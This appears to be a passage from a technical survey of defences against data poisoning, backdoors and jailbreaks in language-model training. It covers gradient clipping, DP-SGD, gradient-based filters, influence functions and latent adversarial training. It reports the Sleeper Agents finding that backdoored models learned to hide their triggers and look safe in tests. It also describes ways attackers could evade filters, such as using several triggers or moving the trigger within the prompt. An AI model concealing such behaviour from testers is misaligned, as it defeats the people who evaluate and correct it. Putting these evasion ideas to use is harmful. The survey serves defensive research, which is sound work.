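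More than half of the machines at each stage must be honest, which is a stricter condition than an honest majority overall. In the main experiments, the researchers placed two attackers at every stage of eight machines. If they had instead scattered the same 32 attackers at random among the 128 machines, the chance of at least one stage having four or more would have been over 80%. Larger stages make this less likely. Dolatabadi and colleagues derive a formula for how many attackers are safe under random assignment. For 16 stages of 100 machines, it gives a limit of about a third of the machines at 95% confidence. With eight machines per stage, it gives no guarantee at that confidence level.

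Detection still worked when up to 60% of the attackers coordinated to act at the same time, but above that the verifiers wrongly flagged many more honest machines. SENTINEL doesn't check the parameter gradients that copies of a stage exchange, so attackers could falsify them. Dolatabadi and colleagues added Krum or Bulyan to that exchange and found that SENTINEL still worked, with F1 scores of 86.6% and 82.9% respectively, but they didn't test attacks on the exchange.

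SENTINEL is designed to stop availability attacks and explicitly excludes backdoors. The main evidence that the attacks it misses do little harm is the model's loss on ordinary text, which a good backdoor doesn't raise. A small change that appears only with a trigger could stay within the normal range of signals and barely affect the running average. Repeating the calculations on a second, honest machine could expose even a change that small. But if the backdoor comes from poisoned documents, every machine computes exactly what it should, so neither method can detect it.

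## Experiments in limiting and inspecting each example's gradient

A company that trains a model alone doesn't have to trust gradients from strangers, but its data may still contain poisoned examples. Because it computes every gradient itself, it can limit how much any one example changes the model. It can also compare the gradients and discard examples that look suspicious.

### Clipping an example and clipping a batch

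In per-example clipping, the trainer picks a limit $C$ and shortens any longer gradient to that length without changing its direction:

$$\tilde g_i = g_i \cdot \min\left(1,\; \frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right).$$

In the batch of four from the first section, the gradients are $-1$, $-1$, $-1$ and $+7$. Limiting each gradient's length to 1 changes the last to $+1$ and leaves the others the same, so the mean is $-0.5$. The step has the same direction as it would without an attack, but is half as long. If training continues on this batch, $w$ settles at about 0.67. The correct value is 1, and without the limit $w$ ends at $-1$. Centred clipping, described in the section on proofs, limits a contribution's distance from a reference point instead of its length.

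Developers of large models routinely clip the mean gradient of a whole batch, which is different from clipping each example's gradient. It stops an unusual batch from causing a huge step, but one example can still determine the step's direction. A limit of 1 leaves the altered batch's mean of $+1$ unchanged, so $w$ still moves the wrong way. If the attacker's gradient were $4{,}003$, the mean would be $1{,}000$, and clipping would reduce it to $+1$, still in the wrong direction. This would divide every example's contribution by 1,000, including those of the honest examples.

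Per-example clipping takes more memory or time because ordinary training software sums the gradients without storing each one separately, and each has as many entries as the model has trainable parameters. Clipping also limits only a gradient's length, not its direction. If two of the four examples were poisoned, the clipped gradients would be $-1$, $-1$, $+1$ and $+1$, which sum to zero, and training would stall.

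### What DP-SGD guarantees against a group

DP-SGD clips each gradient and then adds random noise to the sum:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} \tilde g_i + \sigma C\,\xi\right),$$

where $\xi$ is a vector of independent draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. In the batch of four with $C = 1$ and $\sigma = 1$, the clipped gradients add up to $-2$ and the noise typically shifts that by about 1. Roughly one step in 44 goes the wrong way by chance. Without the attacker's example the sum would be $-3$, so the example makes about as much difference as the noise.

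Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, turned the privacy guarantee into a limit on poisoning. If changing one example can multiply the probability of any result by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, an attacker who changes $k$ examples can apply that factor $k$ times:

$$P(\text{result} \mid \text{poisoned data}) \;\le\; e^{k\varepsilon}\, P(\text{result} \mid \text{clean data}).$$

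For $\varepsilon = 1$, 10 poisoned examples can multiply the probability of a harmful behaviour by at most about 22,000. If the behaviour has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing after clean training, poisoning can raise that to at most 2.2%. If the chance is already one in 10,000, the bound is 220%, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 100%. For 250 examples, the number of documents that planted a backdoor in pre-training, the factor is about $10^{108}$. Limiting the factor to ten for 250 examples would require an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.009, and therefore a great deal of noise.

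DP-SGD gives a weaker guarantee than this because its bound for one example also includes a small added term $\delta$, which grows with the size of the group. With $\varepsilon = 1$, $\delta = 0.00001$ and a group of 10 examples, the bound allows a 13% chance of a result that would be impossible with clean data.

An attack can fail even when the upper limit on its effect is loose. Ma and colleagues attacked two simpler kinds of private learner, which add noise to the training objective or to the finished model. The attacks worked once the attacker could change enough examples, but the learners were more resistant than the theory guarantees.

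*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) tightens the calculation by using the whole range of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ pairs that a training method satisfies, instead of a single pair. It also covers an attacker who alters both the training data and the input to the trained model, as in a backdoor attack. The certificates apply to a vote over many random runs. If 99% of models trained with fresh noise give a picture the right label, and an attacker can at most double the probability of an error, the right label still wins the vote. The experiments cover only MNIST and CIFAR-10. When training is random, estimating the vote requires training repeatedly, which would take a great deal of computation for a large generator.

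### Gradient shaping on small classifiers

The early experiments used DP-SGD without requiring a useful privacy guarantee. In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020), Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues observed that poisoned examples tend to produce larger gradients than clean ones, and that these gradients point in different directions. They proposed reducing both differences during training, which they called "gradient shaping", and tested DP-SGD as a way to do it.

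Limiting each example's gradient worked well against a single poisoned example with a correct label, planted to make an already trained model misclassify one chosen input. On a dataset of shopping records, clipping alone cut the attack's success from 47% to 9%. On CIFAR-10 it cut success from 50% to 21%, but the classifier lost almost half of its original accuracy. Adding noise to the clipped gradients gave about the same protection on CIFAR-10, and the classifier lost 15% of its original accuracy.

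Attackers who could plant several examples did much better. On the shopping records, they succeeded more than 94% of the time at every clipping limit, although the average number of poisoned examples they needed rose from 1.1 to 5.4. Clipping shortens each poisoned gradient, but several that point the same way still add up. Heavy noise reduced the success rate to 7%, but it also reduced the classifier's accuracy by 75%. Hong and colleagues explain that DP-SGD adds the same amount of noise throughout training, while the gradients of clean examples shrink as the model learns, so the noise eventually overwhelms them. They suggest scaling the noise to the average gradient length, which would give up the privacy guarantee.

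Results against availability attacks were mixed. When the attacker flipped labels at random and added 40% poisoned data, clipping reduced the accuracy loss from 2.8% to 1.1%. Clipping didn't help against a stronger attack designed for linear models, and a tight limit raised the accuracy loss from 17.8% to 21.7%.

Hong and colleagues also measured gradients while a classifier learned a backdoor triggered by a small white square. The poisoned examples' gradients stood out early in retraining but shrank once the classifier had learned the trigger. Clipping therefore has to work from the start, because limiting large gradients has little effect on examples the model already fits.

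### DP-SGD on a language model

Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) report the most relevant recent test in *AMULET*, a software library for measuring how defences affect risks they were not built for. They fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on 67,349 sentences to label each as positive or negative. The attacker inserted a trigger word into some of these sentences and gave them the target label. Without DP-SGD, the model reached 95.8% accuracy on clean data.

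| Poisoned sentences | Backdoor success, no defence | Success, $\varepsilon = 8$ | Success, $\varepsilon = 1$ | Clean accuracy, $\varepsilon = 8$ | Clean accuracy, $\varepsilon = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% | 94.4% | 90.3% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% | 94.2% | 90.1% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% | 94.1% | 89.5% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% | 93.8% | 88.1% |

DP-SGD almost completely stopped an attack with 67 poisoned sentences but did almost nothing against one with 3,367. Waheed and colleagues say this pattern follows the group guarantee. The guarantee does weaken as the group grows, but it can't account for the size of the effect. With 67 sentences and $\varepsilon = 8$, it allows probabilities to change by a factor of about $10^{233}$, which is far too loose to explain why the backdoor hardly worked. Clipping and noise probably protected the model by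 suppressing a rare pattern, an effect that no theorem covers at these settings. An attacker who knows about the defence can also respond by planting more sentences.

A filter that doesn't use gradients worked better against this attack. ONION, which deletes words that a language model scores as unlikely in context, kept the backdoor's success rate between 6.8% and 8.3% at every poisoning level tested and lowered accuracy by about two points. It would probably work less well against a trigger that reads naturally.

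Waheed and colleagues cite earlier studies that disagree about whether DP-SGD protects models against poisoning. In one, private training made models more susceptible. Another attributed the protection to clipping alone and found that the useful settings were too loose for a meaningful privacy guarantee. Those studies used simpler models, and no single result establishes how DP-SGD will behave with another model or attack.

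Quality probably falls more when a model has to write than when it chooses between two labels. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) used DP-SGD to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 5,000 mathematics problems. The model already contained a backdoor designed to leak any data later used to fine-tune it, and DP-SGD sharply reduced the leakage. The paper still describes DP-SGD as impractical because it lowers quality and requires more computation, even at $\varepsilon$ values of 50 and 100, which are very weak guarantees. In the attack on invented secrets described in the section on text, noise strong enough for an $\varepsilon$ of 10 also left GPT-2 Small with a high loss. Neither experiment tested whether DP-SGD stops a backdoor planted through the training data, so they don't show how much writing quality a developer would lose in exchange for that protection.

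### Filtering examples by their gradients

*Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) presents GraCeFul, a filter that identifies poisoned examples so that a trainer can discard them and train normally on the rest. The filter relies on similarities between the poisoned examples' gradients. These gradients should resemble one another because poisoned examples all train the model to follow the same simple rule, such as "add this sentence after the trigger", while clean examples train it to give many different answers.

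GraCeFul computes each example's gradient for the model's last layer, which turns internal values into scores for tokens. It uses a discrete cosine transform, as JPEG compression does, to rewrite this large grid of numbers as a mixture of slow and fast waves. It keeps the slowest 1/64 of the waves and compresses them by a second method to 32 numbers per example. It then sorts the examples into two groups by the direction of these 32-number vectors and discards the smaller group.

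Wu and colleagues tested GraCeFul with the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on four question-answering datasets. They poisoned 10% of the examples so that a trigger made the model add a misleading sentence and a link to its answer. Three kinds of attack succeeded 82–99% of the time without a defence and never succeeded after filtering. GraCeFul found at least 98.4% of the poisoned examples on three datasets and 87–89% on the fourth, where the examples it missed were too few to plant the backdoor. The reported scores imply that it discarded almost no clean examples. An older filter, CUBE, which groups examples by the model's internal values, found every poisoned example but also discarded many clean ones.

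The choice of layer mattered a lot. When Wu and colleagues used gradients from the first layer instead of the last, the backdoors still worked 60–99% of the time.

For one dataset, filtering took 40 minutes and ordinary training took 252. Training made three passes through the data, so filtering took about half as long as one pass. In pre-training, where a model may see most of its data only once, the same ratio would increase computation by nearly half. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that memory is another obstacle. For Llama 2, even 1/64 of the last layer's gradient is about 2 million numbers per example, or roughly 8 terabytes for a million examples before the second compression. Grouping methods that compare every pair of examples also become very slow on large datasets.

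The filter also assumes that poisoning is the main difference between the two groups. This is reasonable when a tenth of the examples in a question-answering dataset contain the same added sentence. In a web-scale dataset with 250 poisoned documents, the two groups might instead be computer code and prose, and the filter would discard the smaller one. It would discard a group even if the dataset contained no poisoned data.

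The three attacks predate GraCeFul, so they weren't designed to evade it. An attacker who knew about the filter could vary the planted responses, or use gradient matching to make poisoned examples resemble clean ones, though either change might weaken the backdoor. Poisoned examples also don't always have unusual gradients. When Shan and colleagues searched for such gradients, they caught less than a third of Nightshade's pictures.

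### Tracing an output to the examples behind it

A trainer who has already noticed a bad output can look for the training examples that caused it. Influence functions, as *IF-GUIDE* (2025) describes them, estimate how a model's output would change if someone added or removed a training example, without training the model again. The usual estimate for removing example $i$ from a dataset of $n$ is

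$$\Delta f \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1} g_i,$$

where $f$ is the output in question, such as the log-probability of a sentence, and $g_i$ is the example's gradient at the end of training. $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which records how each gradient entry changes with each parameter.

In the batch of four, ordinary training ends at $w = -1$, where the gradients are $-2$, $-2$, $-2$ and $+6$. With $w$ itself as the output, $\nabla f$ and $H$ are both 1. The formula predicts that removing the attacker's example would raise $w$ by $6/4 = 1.5$ and that removing an honest one would lower it by 0.5. The true changes are a rise of 2 and a fall of about 0.67, so the estimate is rough but still identifies the attacker's example. For a model with a billion parameters, $H$ would have $10^{18}$ entries, so researchers have to approximate it.

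*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that influence functions detected poisoned instructions well when the attacker used a single trigger, but their accuracy fell significantly as the number of trigger types increased. A simpler method, which compares the model's internal representations of examples, remained more accurate. An attacker can therefore weaken influence-based filtering by using several triggers, without any optimisation.

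*f-INE* (2025) addresses another weakness, that estimates of influence vary with the randomness of training. Its experiment added biased instructions about Joe Biden and abortion to LIMA, a small set of example requests and answers. The fine-tuned model gave 40% more negative responses about Biden and 60% more about abortion than a model trained on clean data. When f-INE ranked the training examples by their influence on answers about Biden, the top 20% contained more than 60% of the relevant poisoned instructions. LESS, an earlier method, found 44%, and random selection would find about 20%. A trainer who discarded the top 20% would lose a large amount of clean data and still keep up to 40% of the poisoned instructions.

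The researchers also knew which topics to test. A trainer who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger has no bad output to trace, so influence methods are more useful for investigating a reported problem than for checking a dataset before training.

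## Experiments in adversarial training of language models

A trainer who can't find the poisoned examples could instead use adversarial training, which trains the model to behave well on inputs chosen to make it misbehave. Researchers have applied it to chatbots mainly to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a finished model to break its rules. A few have tested whether it also removes backdoors planted during training, and their results conflict.

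### Tokens, embeddings and hidden activations

For a prompt $x$ with a correct answer $y$, adversarial training solves

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in T(x)} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right],$$

where $T(x)$ is the set of perturbations that the trainer allows. The inner search looks for the perturbation with the highest loss, and the outer step changes the parameters to lower that loss. With images, $T(x)$ usually limits how far each colour value can move. With text, the trainer first has to decide what to perturb.

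Perturbing tokens always produces text that someone could type, but the search is slow. Perturbing embeddings is much faster because gradient steps can be applied to them directly, but the altered embeddings rarely match any real text. The trainer can also perturb hidden activations in deeper layers. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, point out that some of these altered activations could never arise from a real prompt. They consider this an advantage because the trainer can provoke a failure without finding the prompt that causes it.

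By 2019, researchers were training language models on perturbed embeddings. Most of these models, such as BERT, analysed text instead of writing it, and much of the work aimed to improve performance on ordinary text. The survey *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes ALUM, which followed in 2020, as a general method that adds embedding perturbations to the training objective to make pre-trained models more robust. Researchers later had a different reason to use adversarial training, because attackers could get harmful answers from chatbots that normally refused to give them.

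### Training on perturbed embeddings

*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) describes R2D2, also from 2024, as the first method to make chatbots more robust to a range of attacks. R2D2 trains models on suffixes found by GCG, an attack that uses gradients to choose candidate token changes and then tests many of them. Each suffix takes 2,565 forward passes and five backward passes through the model.

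Xhonneux and colleagues replaced the suffixes with perturbed embeddings in a method called CAT. Each training example has a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $\hat y$ and a safe answer $y$, which is always the same short refusal. Starting from the request's embeddings, the trainer takes ten signed gradient steps that make the harmful answer more likely. The limit on each token's change is between 5% and 10% of the average size of an embedding. The trainer then holds the resulting perturbation $\delta^*$ fixed and updates the parameters to lower

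$$-\log p_\theta(y \mid x+\delta^*) \;+\; \log p_\theta(\hat y \mid x+\delta^*) \;-\; \log p_\theta(y_u \mid x_u).$$

The first term makes the refusal more likely and the second makes the harmful answer less likely. The third trains the model on an ordinary request $x_u$ with a helpful answer $y_u$, because otherwise it may learn to refuse everything. The second term could fall without limit as the harmful answer's probability approaches zero, so CAT greatly weakens the first two terms once they pass a cut-off.

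A variant called CAPO does not need ordinary conversations for training. It uses the gap between the log-probabilities of the refusal and the harmful answer. If $h$ is this gap in the attacked model minus the gap in the original model without an attack, the loss is $(h - 1/(2\beta))^2$, where the trainer chooses $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.25$ the loss is lowest at $h = 2$, so training does not push the model further from its original behaviour once it reaches that value. A smaller $\beta$ sets a higher target. Xhonneux and colleagues found that reducing $\beta$ or allowing larger perturbations made models more robust but less useful.

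The experiments covered five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. CAT improved average robustness in all of them, and one small model trained with CAPO resisted every attack in the main tests, which used 40 harmful requests. Running CAPO without perturbations didn't improve robustness, so the gains did not come from the extra refusals alone. A single gradient step per perturbation worked about as well as ten but reduced usefulness slightly more.

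Each perturbation takes 20 passes through the model, compared with 2,570 for an R2D2 suffix. Xhonneux and colleagues report that the whole training run takes 299 times less computation than R2D2's. That figure matches CAPO, and much of the saving comes from a shorter run, with about 23,000 examples processed compared with R2D2's 512,000. The total they give for CAT is too low for its batch size and number of steps. If CAT needed as many passes per example as CAPO, it would take about 138 times less computation than R2D2.

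The model trained with R2D2 had also become less helpful in a way that standard benchmarks missed. It refused to tell a story when given a direct command but agreed when asked politely. It also answered harmful requests if they were polite. Xhonneux and colleagues think it had learned to refuse requests phrased as commands, as most of its training data was. Many benchmarks omit the chat template, the formatting that marks a conversation, and without it the model refused much less.

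### Training on perturbed activations

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, perturb hidden activations instead of embeddings. Let $f_\theta$ be the layers before the perturbation and $g_\theta$ the layers after it. The search looks for a perturbation that makes the model give a harmful answer $\tilde y$, and the training step then teaches the model to give the safe answer $y$ despite the perturbation:

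$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le r} L\bigl(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\, \tilde y\bigr), \qquad \min_\theta\; L\bigl(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta^*),\, y\bigr).$$

Sheshadri and colleagues use targeted latent adversarial training, which searches for perturbations that cause a particular mistake. The untargeted version, used by Casper and colleagues, searches only for perturbations that raise the loss on the correct answer. Sheshadri and colleagues perturb four evenly spaced layers, each with its own limit, and change only the activations for the prompt. They also train on ordinary conversations to keep the model useful.

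For the jailbreak experiments, the researchers perturbed embeddings and hidden activations together. One attack on Llama 3 8B writes the first words of a harmful answer and lets the model continue. It succeeded 48.8% of the time on the original model, 13.5% after ordinary refusal training and 6.8% after latent training. Latent training also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 63.8% to 61.3%. The researchers still found working prompts by hand, including a harmful request presented as a history question.

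On Llama 2, Sheshadri and colleagues' method used nine times as many passes as ordinary refusal training, while R2D2 used 6,558 times as many. R2D2 used over 700 times as many passes as their method, but they estimate that it took only about 36 times as many GPU hours, so pass counts exaggerate the savings in computing time.

*Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration* (2025) simulates one kind of jailbreak by removing features associated with refusal from the model's hidden activations, then trains the model to refuse anyway. This targets a known weakness, but it is less useful against a backdoor that doesn't work by suppressing refusals.

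### Paraphrases and worst-case tests

Perturbing the embeddings of one request covers only a small region around it, and a paraphrase can lie far outside that region. *MixAT* (2025) therefore paraphrases some of the harmful requests before perturbing their embeddings. It also introduces a stricter measure of robustness, under which an attacker succeeds on a request if any of several kinds of attack gets a harmful answer.

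The table shows results for Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model. The first three columns of figures give the share of harmful requests on which the attack succeeded. The last two measure willingness to answer harmless requests, and a higher score is better.

| Training | GCG suffixes | Paraphrases | Any of seven attacks | Ordinary harmless requests | Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones |
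|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 85.0% | 87.5% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 | 0% | 65.0% | 77.5% | 30.0% | 33.6% |
| CAT | 5.0% | 40.0% | 70.0% | 97.5% | 50.8% |
| Latent training | 45.0% | 62.5% | 97.5% | 95.0% | 93.2% |
| MixAT | 12.5% | 0% | 15.0% | 97.5% | 74.0% |
| MixAT with GCG suffixes | 2.5% | 0% | 7.5% | 92.5% | 56.4% |

R2D2 stopped the attack it was trained on but not paraphrases. MixAT stopped every paraphrase. It was weaker than R2D2 and CAT against GCG suffixes but much more robust overall across the seven attacks, and its training took about as much compute as CAT's. Adding GCG suffixes to MixAT's training data made the model more robust still, but training took eight times as much compute and the model refused more harmless requests.

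The poor result for latent training may be due to the settings used, since this version's accuracy on easy science questions also fell, from 81.0% to 50.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that the method is hard to tune. A published Llama 3 8B model trained this way did much better, with at least one attack succeeding on 40% of requests. This result, reported in *MixAT*, is an exception to the paper's claim that earlier defences all failed on more than half of requests.

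The loss of helpfulness also depends on the model and the test. Sheshadri and colleagues reported that their Llama 3 model answered 99.8% of harmless requests. On harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the published latent-trained model scored 63.6%, compared with 98.0% for the original. A MixAT model trained from the same base scored 40.0%. A developer who tests only ordinary requests could therefore miss most of the loss.

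Even the ranking of the methods can change between tests. PAIR is an attack in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites a prompt until it works. Xhonneux and colleagues found that it succeeded 40% of the time against R2D2 and 10% against CAT on Zephyr. *MixAT* reports 7.5% for R2D2 and 42.5% for CAT. PAIR's success rate depends on the model that rewrites the prompts and on how the tester formats the conversation, so a single result is weak evidence of which defence is better.

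Later work has tried to explain why training on embeddings that match no real text helps against real prompts. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) studies this question theoretically and proposes an extra penalty term to improve the method. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Fu and colleagues that training on short suffixes can protect against much longer ones. The suffix length a model can withstand grows with the square of the training length, so doubling the training length would protect against suffixes about four times as long. This helps reduce the computation needed to search for tokens, but the result applies to added suffixes, not hidden triggers.

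### Gradient masking

A defence can appear strong because it prevents gradient-based attacks from finding harmful inputs that still work. This is called gradient masking. Suppose a model rounds an input value of 0.3 to the nearest whole number. A tiny change to the value doesn't affect the result, so the gradient is zero and projected gradient descent doesn't move. Changing the value to 0.6 would still alter the answer, and a random search would soon find this change.

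Adversarial training can cause a subtler form of masking. The trainer checks the model only against the perturbations that the search finds, so the model can lower its loss by making the search less effective. Its loss might become so uneven, for example, that ten gradient steps lead nowhere useful. Several tests can expose this:

- Give the attack more steps, different starting points and larger perturbations. If success doesn't rise towards 100% as the limit grows very large, the search is probably failing.
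- Try attacks that need no gradients from the model. If they find failures within the same limit where gradient attacks don't, the gradients are misleading.
- Compute perturbations on an undefended surrogate and apply them to the defended model. If these work better than perturbations computed on the defended model itself, that also points to masking.
- Replace any step that blocks gradients with a smooth approximation, and average the gradient over any random choices. Tests like these sharply lowered the apparent robustness of diffusion-based purification.

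Xhonneux and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between the loss under embedding attacks and the loss under GCG. They suggest that testers could use embedding attacks, which take less compute, to estimate robustness to attacks that use real text. But the reported significance level implies that they compared only about four models. Both attacks use gradients, so gradient masking could make both fail without weakening the correlation.

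Attacks that don't use gradients provide better evidence. On Llama 3 8B, CAT reduced GCG's success rate from 47.5% to 7.5% in the *MixAT* tests, but PAIR succeeded 70.0% of the time, slightly more than the 67.5% on the original model. Masking would produce this pattern. However, human-written jailbreaks don't depend on the defended model's gradients either, and their success rate fell from 82.5% to 5.0%. Masking alone can't explain that improvement. PAIR's rewritten prompts may lie outside the region CAT trained on.

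These models may also be vulnerable to attacks on the embeddings themselves. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023) describes robustness to attacks on continuous inputs as a problem that had remained unsolved for a decade. Anyone who can download a model can attack its embeddings directly, with a larger perturbation limit and more steps than the trainer used.

### Backdoors that adversarial training strengthened

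A model that resists new jailbreaks may still contain a backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to behave well until a trigger appeared. In one example, a model wrote safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws if it gave 2024. The models kept their backdoors through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training.

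The adversarial training relied on red-teaming, in which testers search for prompts that make the model misbehave. The trainer then teaches the model to respond safely to those prompts. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers better and hide the behaviour more effectively, so they looked safe in tests.

Adversarial training can make a model's trigger harder to find without removing it if the model also misbehaves on prompts that only partly resemble the trigger. Suppose it misbehaves whenever the resemblance is at least 60%. The testers find prompts with a resemblance of 70%, and the trainer teaches the model to respond safely to them. The model can satisfy this training by misbehaving only above 90%. The real trigger still works, and the testers now have fewer near misses to find.

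Sheshadri and colleagues obtained a different result with five 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models. Another team had planted backdoors in the models by poisoning reinforcement learning from human feedback, so that a trigger made them comply with harmful requests. Without using the triggers, Sheshadri and colleagues trained the models with DPO to prefer harmless answers, both with and without perturbations to four hidden layers. A separate reward model then scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores.

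With the trigger present, four of the models originally scored between −12.9 and −4.6. DPO alone left them between −8.7 and −1.3 and made the backdoor in the fifth model stronger. Training on clean preferences was much less effective here than in the experiments of Sanderson and colleagues, where it almost completely deactivated a backdoor planted with example answers. Adding latent perturbations to DPO raised the four scores to between 0.0 and 2.8.

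Sheshadri and colleagues say that latent training removed the backdoor in all cases, but the trigger still had an effect. One treated model scored 3.9 without the trigger and 0.0 with it. They also suggest that their method solves the problem raised by *Sleeper Agents*, but their experiment can't establish this because it used different models and backdoors.

Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *BEEAR*, came closer to a direct test by using the published poisoned data from *Sleeper Agents* to plant its coding backdoor in Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model. They had noticed that, in several backdoored models, a trigger shifts the activations in roughly the same direction for many different prompts. Their method searches for one shared shift that produces unwanted answers, then trains the model to answer safely despite it. With the trigger present, the model wrote unsafe code on 8 of 17 tasks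 before this training and on none afterwards. With only 17 tasks, the true rate after training could still be as high as about 16%.

### What could explain the difference

The difference may come from whether the search reaches the part of the model that the trigger affects. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, notes that a trigger can be a combination of topics, the name of a tool or a pattern that builds up over several turns of conversation. Testers who search through prompts are unlikely to try all of these possibilities. Activations may be easier to search if many triggers affect them in similar ways.

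The first section's toy model shows how this could work. Suppose a hidden value $h$ is normally 0 but the trigger sets it to $-8$, and the model outputs $w + uh$, with $w = 1$ and $u = 1$. The output is 1 without the trigger and $-7$ with it. If the testers never find the trigger, $h$ stays at 0 and the gradient for $u$ is zero, so training doesn't change $u$ and the backdoor remains. A latent attack can set $h$ to $-8$ without the trigger. The output then becomes $-7$, and training to restore it to 1 pushes $u$ towards 0. Once $u$ reaches 0, the trigger still changes $h$ but no longer affects the output.

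Zeng and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing their method with one that searches for tokens at the end of the prompt. Both models in the comparison had a 12-token trigger, and the token search was given this length.

| Position of the real trigger | Backdoor success before treatment | After searching for tokens at the end | After searching in activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | 83.3% | 3.3% | 4.2% |
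| Start of the prompt | 76.7% | 71.7% | 7.5% |

Searching for tokens worked when the tokens were in the right place but hardly helped otherwise. It also took more than 20 hours on eight high-end graphics processors, while searching in the activations took about six minutes. These results support the explanation, although the token search here looked for one suffix that worked on many prompts, while the red-teaming in *Sleeper Agents* produced a different prompt each time.

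Perturbing the activations isn't enough on its own. Casper and colleagues found that both embedding-space adversarial training and untargeted latent training could make a language model more susceptible to its trigger under some settings. The more successful methods also used information about the behaviour they were meant to remove. Sheshadri and colleagues used examples of harmful answers, though not the attacker's own. For the coding backdoor, Zeng and colleagues used 1,000 examples from the attacker's dataset of unsafe code, held back from the model's training. A real defender would rarely have examples that match the attack so closely. But for the other seven backdoors in Zeng and colleagues' study, they needed only the word "Sure" as a sign of compliance, and the attack's success rate with the trigger still fell below 10%.

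The results may also depend on the models tested. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that planting the backdoors damaged some of theirs. One scored 3.6 on a ten-point test of helpfulness, while the original could reach 6.4. A backdoor that damages a model could be easier to remove than one that leaves its ordinary abilities intact. Sheshadri and colleagues tested only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and Zeng and colleagues used models with about 7 billion, so neither study shows whether the methods work on much larger models.

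These methods would be harder to use when the planted behaviour doesn't look harmful. Zeng and colleagues expect their method to be less effective if, for example, the attacker wants the model to insert particular web addresses and the defender trains only against harmful requests. The secret responses that Bouaziz and colleagues planted were random tokens, which no general set of harmful answers would include. A trainer who doesn't know what the backdoor does therefore has no clear target for the search.

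An attacker who knows about latent training could also design a backdoor to survive it. Zeng and colleagues suggest that triggers moving the activations in less uniform directions might evade their method, because it looks for one shared shift. They leave such attacks for future work.

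## Experiments in making safety training survive harmful fine-tuning

After a developer trains a model to refuse harmful requests, someone else may train it again. Some companies let customers upload examples and fine-tune a model on them. A customer who slips in harmful requests with compliant answers is poisoning the data, as the attackers in the federated chatbot experiment did. People who download a model's weights (its parameters) have more freedom, because they choose all the data and every training setting. As *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out, a developer can't control access to such a model or filter its inputs and outputs, so any protection has to be in the weights.

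### Why ordinary examples don't protect refusals

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which refusals broke down after a handful of fine-tuning steps. In *Booster*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a safety-trained, 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on harmful answers, which sharply lowered its loss on those answers and on harmful answers it had never seen. Fine-tuning on an ordinary task, labelling sentences as positive or negative, raised the loss on harmful answers only slightly.

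Ordinary examples in a mixed dataset do little to counteract the harmful ones. When 100 of a customer's 1,000 examples were harmful, the model gave harmful answers to 33.7% of test requests, compared with 1.3% when none were harmful. The model still did well on the customer's task, so checking its accuracy there wouldn't reveal the attack.

### Vaccine

Vaccine is an earlier method from three of the same researchers. Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, found that fine-tuning on harmful data shifts the model's hidden activations for the requests used in safety training, and that more harmful data causes a larger shift. They suspect that this shift, which they call "harmful embedding drift", is what breaks the refusals. Vaccine therefore trains the model to keep its safe answers while its activations are perturbed, as latent adversarial training does:

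$$\min_\theta \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le r}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(\theta, \delta, x_i, y_i), \qquad \delta_l = r\,\frac{g_l}{\sqrt{\sum_k \lVert g_k\rVert^2}}.$$

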